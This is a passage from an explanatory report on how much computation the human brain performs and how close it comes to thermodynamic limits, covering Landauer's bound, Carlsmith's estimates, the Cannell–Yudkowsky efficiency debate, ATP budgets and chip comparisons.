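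He also pointed out that distant bits in the brain are correlated, which could make the cap too low, since correlated bits take less energy to erase together than separately. If the brain erased its redundant signals jointly, it could reset more than 7e21 memory cells per second without breaking the second law of thermodynamics. Joint erasure seems unlikely, because each neuron resets its own voltage with its own ion pumps.

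Wolpert accepted the calculation as a first-pass upper bound, though he thought no physics journal would publish it. He said that anyone who believes the brain needs much more than 1e22 FLOP/s would have to address the calculation. Riedel was very convinced that the brain can't erase more than about 1e22 bits per second.

### Bricks, mortar and steel

If the brain performed ordinary FLOP, its cap would be about 9e20 FLOP/s if each 8-bit FLOP erased 8 bits, and about 1e19 FLOP/s if each erased 512 bits, as in an efficient digital multiplier. But the brain may work in some other way, and Landauer's bound provides no way to convert what neurons do into FLOP.

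Carlsmith illustrates the problem with another version of his bridge analogy. A builder knows that each brick needs a pound of mortar, and that an old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of it. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one. If it is steel, it may contain little mortar, and the builder can't work out from the mortar how many bricks would replace the steel. Mortar stands for erased bits, bricks for FLOP, and steel for the brain's unknown operations.

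Some calculations take many FLOP but need no erasures. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000-by-1,000 grid of numbers takes about two million FLOP. If the grid is invertible, meaning the original list can be recovered from the result, the calculation loses no information, so its minimum heat is zero (own example).

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), Paul Christiano gives a biological example in which proteins could multiply by large matrices directly. Landauer's bound would require those matrices to be invertible or, more restrictively, unitary, but unitary matrices are as useful for deep learning as any other. He therefore thinks that the energy needed for erasure can't, by itself, cap the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that he doesn't find unitary matrices a helpful example of what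 the brain could be doing.

The limit method therefore depends on the ratio in the following formula:

FLOP/s needed = erasures per second × (FLOP needed ÷ bits erased).

The cap of 7e21 FLOP/s is correct only if matching the brain takes at most one FLOP per bit the brain erases. Carlsmith reports that most of the experts he asked thought it would take several orders of magnitude fewer.

### Whether useful computation has to erase

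Some of the experts' reasons concern algorithms. Kaplan's rule of about one erased bit per operation reflects his view that computing systems rarely do many complicated things with a bit before discarding it. He allows that transforming something like an image without erasures might raise the requirement by a small factor. Riedel notes that the programs people write use many irreversible steps. He also told Open Philanthropy that perception means discarding information. For example, when someone throws a rock at your head, trillions of photons reach your eyes, and your brain has to reduce them to a choice between dodging left and dodging right.

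The rock example shows that the brain must erase some bits, but not that it erases one per operation. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the retina takes in 36 gigabits per second and sends 20 megabits per second to the brain. Even if the brain eventually erased all 36 gigabits, a brain doing 1e15 operations per second would do about 30,000 operations per erased bit (own arithmetic). Step 4 holds only if the brain also erases its intermediate results.

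Riedel uses factoring large numbers as an example of a useful task that takes vastly more operations than it has input bits, and so must erase many bits if its steps are irreversible. Carlsmith cites factoring a product of two primes as a task that in principle needs no erasures, because each product has only one pair of prime factors and the answer therefore determines the input. Both are right, because reversible steps avoid the erasures Riedel describes.

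Christiano doubts that irreversible steps are the default. Engineers have to redesign a conventional computer to make it reversible, but evolution didn't start from a conventional computer. If cells contained parts that could compute reversibly, brains might have relied on them from the beginning.

Models of neurons provide some evidence for step 4. In many of them, the voltage across a neuron's membrane carries information, which the neuron erases when it resets the voltage after firing. However, Carlsmith warns that the limit method loses its point if it depends on such models. A forecaster who already knew how neurons compute could count the FLOP directly.

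### What the brain's parts waste

The hardware arguments replace step 4 with the claim that each useful operation in the brain dissipates at least 0.69 kT as heat, even if it erases nothing. That amount is Landauer's bound for erasing one random bit. Dividing the brain's power by 0.69 kT gives the same 7e21 operations per second as before.

The energy use of biological processes supports this claim. Carlsmith collected most of the figures in the table, which also includes the V100 graphics chip for comparison. The last column is this report's own arithmetic, except for the V100.

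| Event | Energy dissipated | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one random bit, at minimum | 0.69 kT | 1 |
| Splitting one ATP molecule | about 25 kT | about 36 |
| Handling one bit at a synapse or in a cell | 1e5 to 1e8 kT | about 1e5 to 1e8 |
| One FLOP on a V100 | about 7e8 kT | about 1e9 |
| One spike in the cortex | 1e10 to 1e11 kT | about 1e10 to 1e11 |

A spike in the cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the main energy supply of cells. Wolpert pointed out that a neuron uses all this energy to send a single bit along its length. The estimate for synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other, comes from a 1998 paper by Laughlin and others. Carlsmith says he isn't sure what counts as a bit in that paper.

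Kaplan gave Open Philanthropy several reasons to think neurons can't avoid this waste. To make its signals stand out from thermal noise, a cell has to use energy that it can't recover. Synapses send signals by letting molecules diffuse, and diffusion always creates entropy. A neuron that computed with almost no waste would need a highly specialised component in a carefully controlled environment, and that component would be hard to keep working for long.

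Christiano adds that an ordinary computer can use energy to force its parts into the state that the next step requires. A reversible computer can't do this, so it has to work properly whatever state each relevant part is in. He expects that physicists, chemists and computer engineers would generally find it extremely unlikely that the brain erases less than one bit per FLOP of useful work. He told Open Philanthropy that if the brain did, it would be far more impressive than any other known biological machinery.

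Michael Frank, an advocate of reversible computing, was the main dissenter. *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (Open Philanthropy, 2020) covers his views on whether Landauer's principle applies to the brain. Carlsmith reports that Frank thinks some processes in the brain might come close to thermodynamic reversibility and play a part in computation. However, Frank sees no evidence that biology is doing anything like what engineers of reversible computers attempt.

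Some biological machinery gets much closer to Landauer's bound of 0.69 kT per operation than neurons seem to. Ribosomes, which build proteins by reading genetic instructions, use about 10 times the theoretical minimum energy according to the paper that Carlsmith cites. Wolpert, who co-wrote a paper on the subject, put the figure at about 100 times. If every useful operation in the brain used 10 to 100 times Landauer's bound, the cap would fall to between 7e19 and 7e20 operations per second (own arithmetic). Neither ribosome figure is evidence that biology can get below the bound.

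### Whether one FLOP is enough

A physical event can involve little energy and still take an enormous number of FLOP to simulate. A small protein releases roughly 10 kT when it folds into its working shape, but simulating the folding atom by atom can take more than 1e15 FLOP (own estimate). If thinking depended on this kind of physical detail, step 5 would be badly wrong.

Step 5 assumes that only a simple summary of each event matters. This is true of computer chips. Simulating the physics of a single transistor takes far more than one FLOP, but a program only depends on whether the transistor is on or off. Riedel thinks the brain is probably similar. He told Open Philanthropy that it is very reasonable to infer that less than 1e22 FLOP/s would be enough, provided that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead. He saw a small chance that this condition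 is false, but said he would be fairly shocked if it were. Wolpert was more cautious about simulating the brain in detail, because its biochemistry may directly perform some operations that are difficult to reproduce in silicon. A simulation could then take much more computation than the task itself.

Christiano addressed steps 4 and 5 together. He would be extremely surprised if the brain got more useful computation from one ATP molecule than engineers get from one FLOP, and he would be very willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to match one FLOP.

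The brain runs on about 20 watts and each ATP molecule releases roughly 25 kT, so the brain can use at most about 2e20 molecules per second. A physiological estimate that the cortex uses 3.4e21 molecules per minute and 44% of the brain's energy implies a similar figure, about 1.3e20 molecules per second for the whole brain (own arithmetic). If the brain needs one ATP molecule per FLOP, the cap is between 1e20 and 2e20 FLOP/s. If it needs at least ten, Carlsmith calculates that the cap is under 2e19 FLOP/s. Christiano told Open Philanthropy he was very confident that 1e20 FLOP/s is enough.

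The bet is only an expert's judgment, but ATP is a better unit for this purpose than the erased bit. Biologists can measure how much ATP the brain consumes and know it powers most of what neurons do, but nobody can count the bits the brain erases.

### Why Landauer's bound does so little of the work

The limit method was supposed to convert energy to erasures, and then erasures to FLOP. The hardware arguments leave out the erasures. According to these arguments, the brain's parts are too wasteful for an operation worth a FLOP to use less than 0.69 kT. Carlsmith finds this persuasive, but points out that without erasures in the argument, there is no special reason to use 0.69 kT as the threshold. The energy from one ATP molecule would work equally well as the threshold and would give a cap dozens of times lower.

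The algorithmic arguments do use Landauer's bound, because they rest on the claim that useful operations erase bits. But Carlsmith doesn't find them decisive, since any computation can in principle be made reversible. He still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7e21 FLOP/s, mostly because several experts were confident that it doesn't and because his other methods give lower estimates.

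The cap is therefore much less certain than Landauer's bound. By the second law, erasing 7e21 random bits per second at body temperature must release at least 20 watts of heat. The claim that 7e21 FLOP/s would be enough depends on biology, engineering experience and the judgment of a small group of experts. Carlsmith also warns that his experts were not a representative sample, and that his way of finding them may have favoured people who expect low requirements.

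Kaplan thinks the brain's actual computation is so far below the cap that Landauer's bound is barely relevant. He compared the method to capping fraudulent votes in an American presidential election at the world's population. But he told Open Philanthropy that the cap is useful for answering people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes, or that matching it would require extremely detailed biological simulations.

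### The cap beside Carlsmith's other estimates

Carlsmith puts the most weight on the *mechanistic method*, which estimates the FLOP/s needed to model what neurons and synapses do. He estimates that 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. At one FLOP per arrival, this comes to 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s. Allowing up to 100 FLOP per arrival, to cover learning and the processing in a neuron's branches, raises the top of the range to 1e17 FLOP/s.

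The energy budget supports the lower part of this range if spikes are the basic unit of computation. At 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike, 20 watts could power about 8e10 spikes per second, slightly under one per neuron. The average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so 8e13 to 8e14 spikes would arrive at synapses each second (own arithmetic). This estimate is far more informative than 7e21, but it assumes that the brain computes mainly with spikes.

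The *functional method* starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could match the retina with 1e9 calculations per second. The whole brain would need 1,000 to a million times that, depending on whether the scaling is by mass, energy, neurons or synapses. Estimates based on newer neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells are much higher.

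Carlsmith also compares image-recognition software with the visual cortex, but has to guess what share of the cortex's work the software replaces. He likens the difficulty to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

The *communication method* compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano used an estimate of 10 bits per spike to calculate that the brain sends about 1e9 bytes per second over long distances, compared with 3e11 for a V100's connections to other chips. If evolution and engineers balance communication and arithmetic in similar ways, the brain would compute no faster than the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith has not checked this estimate closely and gives it little weight.

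The table compares the methods.

| Method | Basis | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | One FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse | 1e13 to 1e15 |
| Mechanistic | More FLOP for learning and neurons' branches | 1e15 to 1e17 |
| Mechanistic | A large neural network for every neuron | 1e21 |
| Functional | Moravec's estimate for the retina | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Functional | Networks that predict retinal spikes | 1e16 to 1e20 |
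| Functional | Image recognition and the visual cortex | 1e13 to 3e17 |
| Communication | Comparison with a V100 | up to 1e14 |
| Communication | Ratios in supercomputers | 1e16 to 3e17 |
| Limit | One ATP molecule per FLOP | 1e20 |
| Limit | Eight erased bits per FLOP | 1e21 |
| Limit | One erased bit, or 0.69 kT, per FLOP | 7e21 |

Only one of the other estimates comes close to the cap. In 2020, Beniaguev and others trained a neural network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and needed a very large network to do it. Using one such network for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons would take 1e21 FLOP/s, or 1e10 per neuron.

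Under Landauer's bound, each neuron's share of the brain's 20 watts is enough to erase about 6.7e10 bits per second. A neuron performing 1e10 ordinary 8-bit FLOP per second would have to erase slightly more, 8e10 bits. It would also have to get between five and ten FLOP from each ATP molecule (own arithmetic). The limit method therefore gives reason to doubt that neurons perform that much arithmetic, but it can't show that a computer could imitate them with less. Carlsmith gives the estimate little weight for a different reason, that smaller networks may turn out to be good enough.

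He also gives probabilities for one type of model, in which a unit for each neuron and a connection for each synapse play roughly the same roles as in the brain.

| FLOP/s needed to run the model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 1e13 | about 15% |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | about 30% |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | about 30% |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | about 20% |
| Over 1e21 | about 5% |

About 60% of the probability falls between 1e13 and 1e17, and the median is around 1e15. The 5% probability above 1e21 applies only to this kind of model. Carlsmith gives a less specific estimate, under 10%, that matching the brain's abilities by any method would take more than 1e21.

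He assigns a 5% probability to values above 1e21, partly because the experts could be wrong. The brain might also rely on analog physics, precise timing or complex chemistry that uses little energy in a cell but takes a great many FLOP to reproduce. Landauer's bound can't rule this out, because it limits only how many bits the brain can erase.

Even a completely reliable cap at 1e21 FLOP/s would hardly change Carlsmith's estimate. If the probability within each of his ranges is spread evenly across orders of magnitude, removing everything above 1e21 lowers the median from about 2e15 to about 1.5e15 FLOP/s (own arithmetic). The cap matters more to someone who starts with a much wider range. Carlsmith found that some experts took figures around 1e21 or higher seriously, or had no firm view.

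### What has changed since 2020

Jacob Cannell's later essay *Brain Efficiency* reached a much lower estimate than the cap. In the discussion of the essay, he argued that about 1,000 graphics chips could already run about 1,000 copies of one brain-sized neural network if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets. By his figures, each copy would use about a kilowatt, 100 times the power of a brain. Recent chips perform about 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s, depending on the model and number format, so his estimate of about one chip per brain falls near the middle of Carlsmith's range. Cannell also claimed that the brain works close to physical limits, and *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* offered a reward for checking this and other claims.

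Better chips have also brought the cap closer to what hardware can reach. At 16 erased bits per 16-bit FLOP, the brain's 6.7e21 erasures per second correspond to about 4.2e20 FLOP/s. In 2020 that would have taken about 4.2 million V100s, costing around $42 billion. Today it would take about 190,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which would draw up to 190 megawatts (own arithmetic from the chips' ratings). If steps 4 and 5 are right, a cluster of that size can do enough raw arithmetic to match one human brain, given the right program, even if the brain computes as much as Landauer's bound allows.

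## How close the brain comes to the limit

The cap of 7e21 FLOP/s is based on the assumption that the brain erases bits with as little energy as physics allows. If the brain wastes most of its energy, machines could one day do far better. Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that if the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than practical limits allow, hardware could keep improving by about that much after matching it. He put this at perhaps two decades of progress, or much less if AI systems took over the design work. But if the brain is already near the limit, machines will match it only after using up most of the possible improvement, and a sudden leap far beyond it becomes less likely.

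Two decades looks too short for a gain of six orders of magnitude, which would take about 41 years at the 40% annual improvement that Epoch AI found for AI chips (own arithmetic). Whether the brain is efficient matters at either pace.

### Half a million times the limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to cause human extinction, thinks the brain is far from the limit. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote that neurons and synapses are 500,000 times further from the limit than ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP. Cannell quotes his reasoning in a reply, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023).

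Yudkowsky argues that ATP synthase may be close to 100% efficient because it is over 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Evolution has had much less time to perfect large, complicated things like brains. After a spike, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of its membrane before it can fire again. He concludes that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature.

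He gives no calculation there, but the figure can be checked. The pump that restores a neuron's charge moves three sodium ions for each ATP molecule it splits, and splitting one ATP releases about 36 times the energy of Landauer's bound. Pumping 3,000 ions therefore takes about 36,000 times the bound, and reaching half a million times takes about 42,000 ions (own arithmetic). The figure is plausible for one stretch of membrane, but a stretch of membrane is not a unit of computation. A whole spike uses 1e10 to 1e11 times the bound, and dividing that among the 1,000 to 10,000 synapses it reaches gives 1e6 to 1e8 times the bound per synapse. The answer can therefore vary by several orders of magnitude depending on what is counted.

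### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell thinks Yudkowsky compared the brain with a minimum that no ordinary computer could approach. Cannell calculates a higher minimum from the energy that reliable signals, wires and synapses require.

Cannell starts with the energy a bit needs so that thermal noise rarely flips it. He measures this in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt, 1.6e-19 joules, or about 56 times Landauer's bound at room temperature (own arithmetic). By his formula, a bit with 0.1 eV flips about 1% of the time, while 1 eV makes errors extremely rare. He assumes that the machine loses this energy each time it handles the bit.

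Cannell then models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at these energies. Each tile loses 0.1 to 1 eV when it passes a bit to the next, so sending a bit one millimetre, across a million tiles, takes roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules (1 femtojoule is 1e-15 joules). Wires in real chips use about this much, which he considers strong support for the model. For the brain, he gets 0.1 to 1 watt, using an average of 10 bits per second in each wire. Those numbers imply about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, the fibres that carry signals out of neurons and into them (own arithmetic).

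Finally, he treats each signal that arrives at a synapse as an analog multiplication by the synapse's strength. The number of particles that cross the membrane represents the result, and it varies at random. He calculates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles, and notes that roughly that many ions cross the receiving membrane in a typical transmission. At 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication uses about 10,000 eV, or 1.6e-15 joules, and all the brain's synapses together need 0.1 to 1 watt.

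Wires and synapses together come to two watts at most. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, so he concludes that the brain is probably within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size.

Cannell checks this against graphics chips. He estimates that the chips of 2021 used 10 to 100 times their minimum possible energy, and that the brain uses about 30 times less energy than such a chip for similar throughput. Ho and colleagues later put the H100's energy efficiency about 207 times below the ceiling for its type of chip. Dividing 207 by 30, which is this report's own arithmetic, puts the brain about 7 times below that ceiling and fits Cannell's conclusion. But this holds only if the brain performs about as many operations per second as the chip. If it performs a tenth as many, it is about 70 times below the ceiling.

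Cannell's minimum for one multiplication, 1.6e-15 joules, is about 540,000 times Landauer's bound for one bit (own arithmetic). Yudkowsky says the brain is inefficient by almost exactly the same factor. A brain could be half a million times above Landauer's bound and still match the best analog device that Cannell thinks engineers could build. The two mostly disagree about which minimum to use.

### Which parts physics requires

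In April 2023, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil attacked each part of Cannell's minimum in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

DaemonicSigil replied that a machine can recover the energy that protects a bit, so it has to dissipate only kT ln 2 however reliable the bit is. Cannell had relied on a section of a paper by Michael Frank, but Frank was temporarily assuming there that the computer throws the whole signal away. Cannell answered that kT ln 2 applies only to a process that takes infinite time or fails half the time. He is right that speed takes extra energy, but his claim about failures conflicts with the experiment by Jun and colleagues, who erased a bit completely and still came close to the bound.

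DaemonicSigil also argued that a computer need not use analog signals to multiply. A digital machine that discards two 8-bit inputs erases at most 16 bits, which requires a minimum of about 0.32 eV, compared with thousands of eV for Cannell's analog multiplication. Even if the brain needed the noise that comes with analog signals, this would not support Cannell's argument, because a machine can gain energy by taking in random bits from its surroundings.

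This is correct as thermodynamics but changes little for ordinary chips, because the 0.32 eV covers only the discarded inputs. An 8-bit multiplication at the ceiling of Ho and colleagues takes about 8.3e-16 joules, or 5,200 eV, because ordinary gates and wires discard their signals (own arithmetic). An ideal conventional digital chip would therefore use about half as much energy as Cannell's analog device.

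The third objection is that moving a bit along a wire doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving it. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard drive full of data drifting through space, which carries the data any distance without using energy. Whoever stops the drive can recover the energy that set it moving. Cannell had already granted that light and superconductors can carry signals with little loss, but he called them impractical inside a chip because light's wavelength is about a thousand times too long and superconducting wires must be kept cold. DaemonicSigil thought superconductors more promising, since some work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. He also objected that a prediction about what inventors will find practical is much less secure than the second law, and that Cannell was using the authority of thermodynamics to support an argument about engineering.

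Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which, like the brain, erase information and throw away their signal energy. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he accepts that fully reversible computers are possible in theory but expects enormous penalties in size and speed.

He also argued that Yudkowsky must have meant conventional computers too, since ion pumping would be irrelevant to an exotic machine. That reading seems strained. Yudkowsky wrote of the thermodynamic limit at the brain's temperature, which is how people usually describe Landauer's bound. His standard of comparison, ATP synthase, is efficient because it runs almost reversibly, and in some conditions it even runs backwards and splits ATP. It therefore makes more sense as a standard for thermodynamic efficiency than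 for ordinary logic gates.

### The trouble with the tiles

The wire model drew the most serious technical criticism. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued that the resistance, capacitance and inductance of each length of wire fully determine its electrical behaviour, so the wavelength of the electrons makes no further difference.

Byrnes used a chip wire a tenth of a millimetre long to show why the tiles are misleading. If a circuit raises the voltage at one end over a tenth of a nanosecond, a signal travelling at half the speed of light crosses the wire in less than a hundredth of that time (own arithmetic), so the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. Landauer's bound applies to copying a bit over an old one because four possible combinations of old and new bits become two. In this wire, the parts never hold different bits, so no combinations merge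 and the bound doesn't apply to each nanometre.

Another commenter, spxtr, used an existing type of cable to show that Cannell's minimum isn't a law of nature. From the specifications of a rigid coaxial cable, he calculated that one watt sent through 100 metres of it at 5 gigahertz loses about nine-tenths of its power as heat. The remaining signal is still so far above thermal noise that, in theory, it can carry 160 billion bits per second. The heat comes to about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, roughly 180 times less than Cannell's lowest figure (own arithmetic from spxtr's numbers). The cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain, and no practical receiver would read the signal at the theoretical rate.

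The model probably matched real chips because of the voltages and wire shapes that engineers use. With Ho and colleagues' capacitance for chip wires and a 0.7-volt supply, the formula CV² gives 98 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is Cannell's upper figure. At 0.1 volts it gives only 2 femtojoules, a fifth of his lower figure (own arithmetic).

Unlike a metal wire, an axon regenerates the spike along its length by letting ions in and pumping them out again. This dissipates energy, but the amount depends on the biology of membranes, and the tile model gives no independent reason to think it is close to a minimum.

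The prize contest drew more than 100 technical comments. In July 2023, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* announced four winners: Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, a co-author of the chip model by Ho and colleagues. Each received $150, part of it from Cannell. The contest's organiser, who called himself a layman, rewarded new arguments and did not rule on who was right. He had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view, but he now thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

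Another dispute was about the brain's size. Shorter wires use less energy, so a smaller brain could be more efficient, and Cannell thought the brain might be ten times wider than it needs to be. He argued that heat prevents it from shrinking, because a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin. That calculation assumes that the brain cools only by radiating, but blood carries the heat away. A critic calculated that halving every dimension would also halve the heat from the wires, and that the temperature would stay the same because the heat would have half as far to travel. Cannell doubted that a coolant could remove the heat fast enough, since the surface area would fall to a quarter. They did not settle the question, so a gain of up to ten times in the efficiency of the brain's wiring remains possible.

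### What neurons actually use

Neuroscientists have estimated the energy per bit more directly. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy used to send signals from the energy used to compute with them. In an earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they estimated that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The communication figure is at least 3.5 times what Cannell's model gives for the wiring of the whole brain.

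Levy and Calvert also found that even the computing part uses about 1e8 times the minimum possible energy per bit. This ratio is much higher than Yudkowsky's half a million, but it counts only the information in a neuron's output, and a neuron adds up about 2,000 incoming signals before it fires. If each spike carries about five bits, the neuron uses about 250,000 times the bound for each incoming signal (own arithmetic). Both figures fall within the 1e5 to 1e8 kT per bit that Carlsmith takes from Laughlin and others.

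Estimates of how close the brain's computing comes to the limit depend heavily on what counts as communication. In an earlier paper with the same lead researcher, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) assigned 99.998% of the energy to communication, a ratio of about 50,000 to 1, compared with 35 to 1 in the later paper. With so little energy left for computation, they predicted that one aspect of it runs close to the physical limit. Counting nearly all of a neuron's activity as communication can make its computing look almost perfectly efficient. A forecaster should use the total energy, because a brain can't work without sending signals.

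Another estimate starts from how much ATP a synapse uses. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) reports that an average synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per second. By Cannell's figure, a synapse receives a signal about once every two seconds. Together these give about 4.7e-14 joules per signal, or 16 million times the bound (own arithmetic). This includes the synapse's upkeep, so it is a high estimate for the signal alone.

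Some molecular machinery inside cells comes far closer to the limit than this. *Dissipation during the Gating Cycle of the Bacterial Mechanosensitive Ion Channel* (2023) cites estimates that copying DNA takes about 100 times Landauer's bound, which is no closer to the bound than ribosomes get, though Cannell wrote that cells copy DNA using near-minimal energy. *Impedance Matching and the Choice Between Alternative Pathways* (2020) gives a range of 20 to 10,000 times the bound for molecular systems. One reason for the gap is that cells power most of their work with whole ATP molecules, while erasing a bit needs only about 3% of the energy from one, by the figures in *Omnipresent Maxwell's demons orchestrate information management in living cells* (2019).

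The 2023 study measured a valve in a bacterium's membrane that opens when the membrane stretches and needs no ATP. The energy it dissipates in opening and closing is close to Landauer's bound. Neurons have related valves, called ion channels, that respond to voltage. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) assumes that these channels also switch at Landauer's bound, and estimates that the cortex performs more than 1.2e21 logical operations per second. At body temperature, that many operations would use 3.6 watts (own arithmetic), so the estimate seems to be an energy budget divided by Landauer's bound. It also leaves out the main energy use, which is pumping back the ions that rush through an open channel and amplify the signal.

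Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* describes a more extreme claim, based on a theoretical framework, that the brain's computation and communication need only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. The 79% is the reciprocal of 1.26. That figure is calculated from a model of electrical patterns, and it conflicts with the ATP budget by a factor of about 1e5 or more on any of the counts above. It deserves little weight unless someone explains where the rest of the brain's energy goes.

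### Two limits, two answers

The next table takes the 4.7e-14 joules that a synapse uses per signal and compares it with several possible minimums (own arithmetic).

| Minimum | Energy per operation | Energy used by a synapse, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's bound for one bit | 3.0e-21 J | 16 million |
| Landauer's bound for 16 bits, the inputs of an 8-bit multiplication | 4.8e-20 J | 1 million |
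| Analog multiplication at 5 bits, with 1,000 particles | 1.6e-17 J | 3,000 |
| Digital 8-bit multiplication at the Ho ceiling | 8.3e-16 J | 56 |
| Cannell's analog 8-bit multiplication | 1.6e-15 J | 30 |

Yudkowsky's claim holds for the thermodynamic limit. The brain is about six orders of magnitude from Landauer's bound, and further if a synapse does the equivalent of less than an 8-bit multiplication. Cannell's original statement that the brain is near thermodynamic limits is therefore wrong, and he has withdrawn it.

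Measured against conventional hardware, the brain uses 30 to 60 times the minimum energy if synapses work at 8-bit precision, so Cannell's claim of one order of magnitude is roughly right but somewhat low. At 5 bits the minimum is lower, because an analog device needs four times as many particles for each extra bit, and the brain uses 3,000 times that minimum. Cannell cites measurements that put hippocampal synapses at about 5 bits on average, but he argues that the most precise synapses use most of the energy and that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well.

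The remaining disagreement is therefore about what a synapse does. During the contest, Yudkowsky asked why one spike should need some 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cell has to pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it as it learns, and that a synapse that only computed a one-bit AND would be very wasteful. Another commenter pointed out that even if an accurate model of a synapse needs 8-bit arithmetic, the thinking that the synapse contributes to may not. Energy measurements can't settle this because they don't show the minimum energy the brain's computation requires.

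The relevant limit also depends on the forecast. Cannell was arguing against a scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable within hours or days on its existing hardware. Physical limits on future chips matter little to that scenario, because new code can't change how much energy a chip uses per operation. For chips built in the next ten or fifteen years, the conventional minimums in the table apply, and they allow between 30 and 3,000 times the brain's efficiency. Nvidia's B200 uses about 2.2e-13 joules for an 8-bit operation, not counting the energy needed to fetch numbers from memory, which makes it about five times less efficient than a synapse (own arithmetic). Over longer periods, reversible or superconducting machines could make the thermodynamic limit relevant.

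Fetching numbers from memory adds much more. Cannell estimates that a graphics chip reading every weight of a brain-sized network from its main memory 100 times a second would draw about 300 kilowatts for that alone. The brain avoids this by keeping each weight in the synapse that uses it, so it sends about 10,000 times fewer values over long distances. This is the best part of his case for the brain's design, and it doesn't depend on the tile model, because ordinary chips use a lot of energy to move data whatever the physical minimum is. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites figures in which fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

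Several critics doubted that energy efficiency matters this much for forecasts. A brain is limited to about 20 watts, but a machine can draw as much power as its owner will pay for. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* noted that a human-level machine would still be very cheap with a $2,000 annual electricity bill. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that buys a steady 2.3 kilowatts, more than 100 times the brain's power (own arithmetic). Cannell agreed that chip supply constrains the first such machines more than energy does, but he expects energy's share of the cost to grow as chips get cheaper.

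## Algorithmic overhead and what physics leaves open

Physics sets a minimum energy for each operation, but the power a human-level machine draws also depends on how many operations its program uses. Today's programs may use far more than the task requires.

*Algorithmic overhead* is the ratio of the number of operations a program uses to the number the most efficient program for the same task would use. If one program takes 1e12 FLOP for a task that another does with 1e9, the first has an overhead of at least 1,000. Its overhead could be higher, because a program more efficient than both may exist.

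In a hardware forecast, four ratios can account for the difference between the number of operations a task needs and the number someone pays for. The table gives an example of each.

| Ratio | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating a mechanism ÷ performing its function | An H100 chip simulated transistor by transistor | 150,000 or more |
| Program used ÷ best possible program | ResNet-152 against EfficientNet-B2, for one photograph | at least 10 |
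| Training ÷ running once | ResNet-152 | 1 billion |
| A chip's peak operations ÷ those it delivers | Google training its PaLM language model | about 2 |

Strictly, only the first two are algorithmic overhead. Training is the computation used to find the program, and idle arithmetic units are a hardware inefficiency. A forecaster who uses a single number to account for inefficiency has to decide which of the four it covers.

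### Simulating a chip

Suppose someone had an H100 without knowing what it was for, and copied it in software by updating every transistor once per clock cycle. The chip has about 150,000 transistors for every 16-bit FLOP it performs in a cycle, so even at one FLOP per update, the copy would need about 150,000 FLOP to reproduce each of the chip's FLOP. Simulating the voltages in every transistor, with 1,000 time steps per cycle and 10 FLOP per step, would take 1.5 billion FLOP per FLOP reproduced. Running that simulation as fast as the real H100 would take about 650 million of Nvidia's newer B200s (own arithmetic).

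The limit method gives a poor estimate of this chip's computation. An H100 draws 700 watts, enough to erase 2.4e23 bits per second at room temperature. At one FLOP per bit erased, the method caps the chip's computation at 240 million times what it actually does. Yet the detailed voltage simulation of the chip needs six times more computation than this cap allows (own arithmetic).

Full access to a mechanism doesn't always reveal its function either. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, and studied it with standard neuroscience methods. They could observe and change any part of it. The methods found structure in the data but didn't usefully explain how the processor handles information.

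### Simulating a neuron

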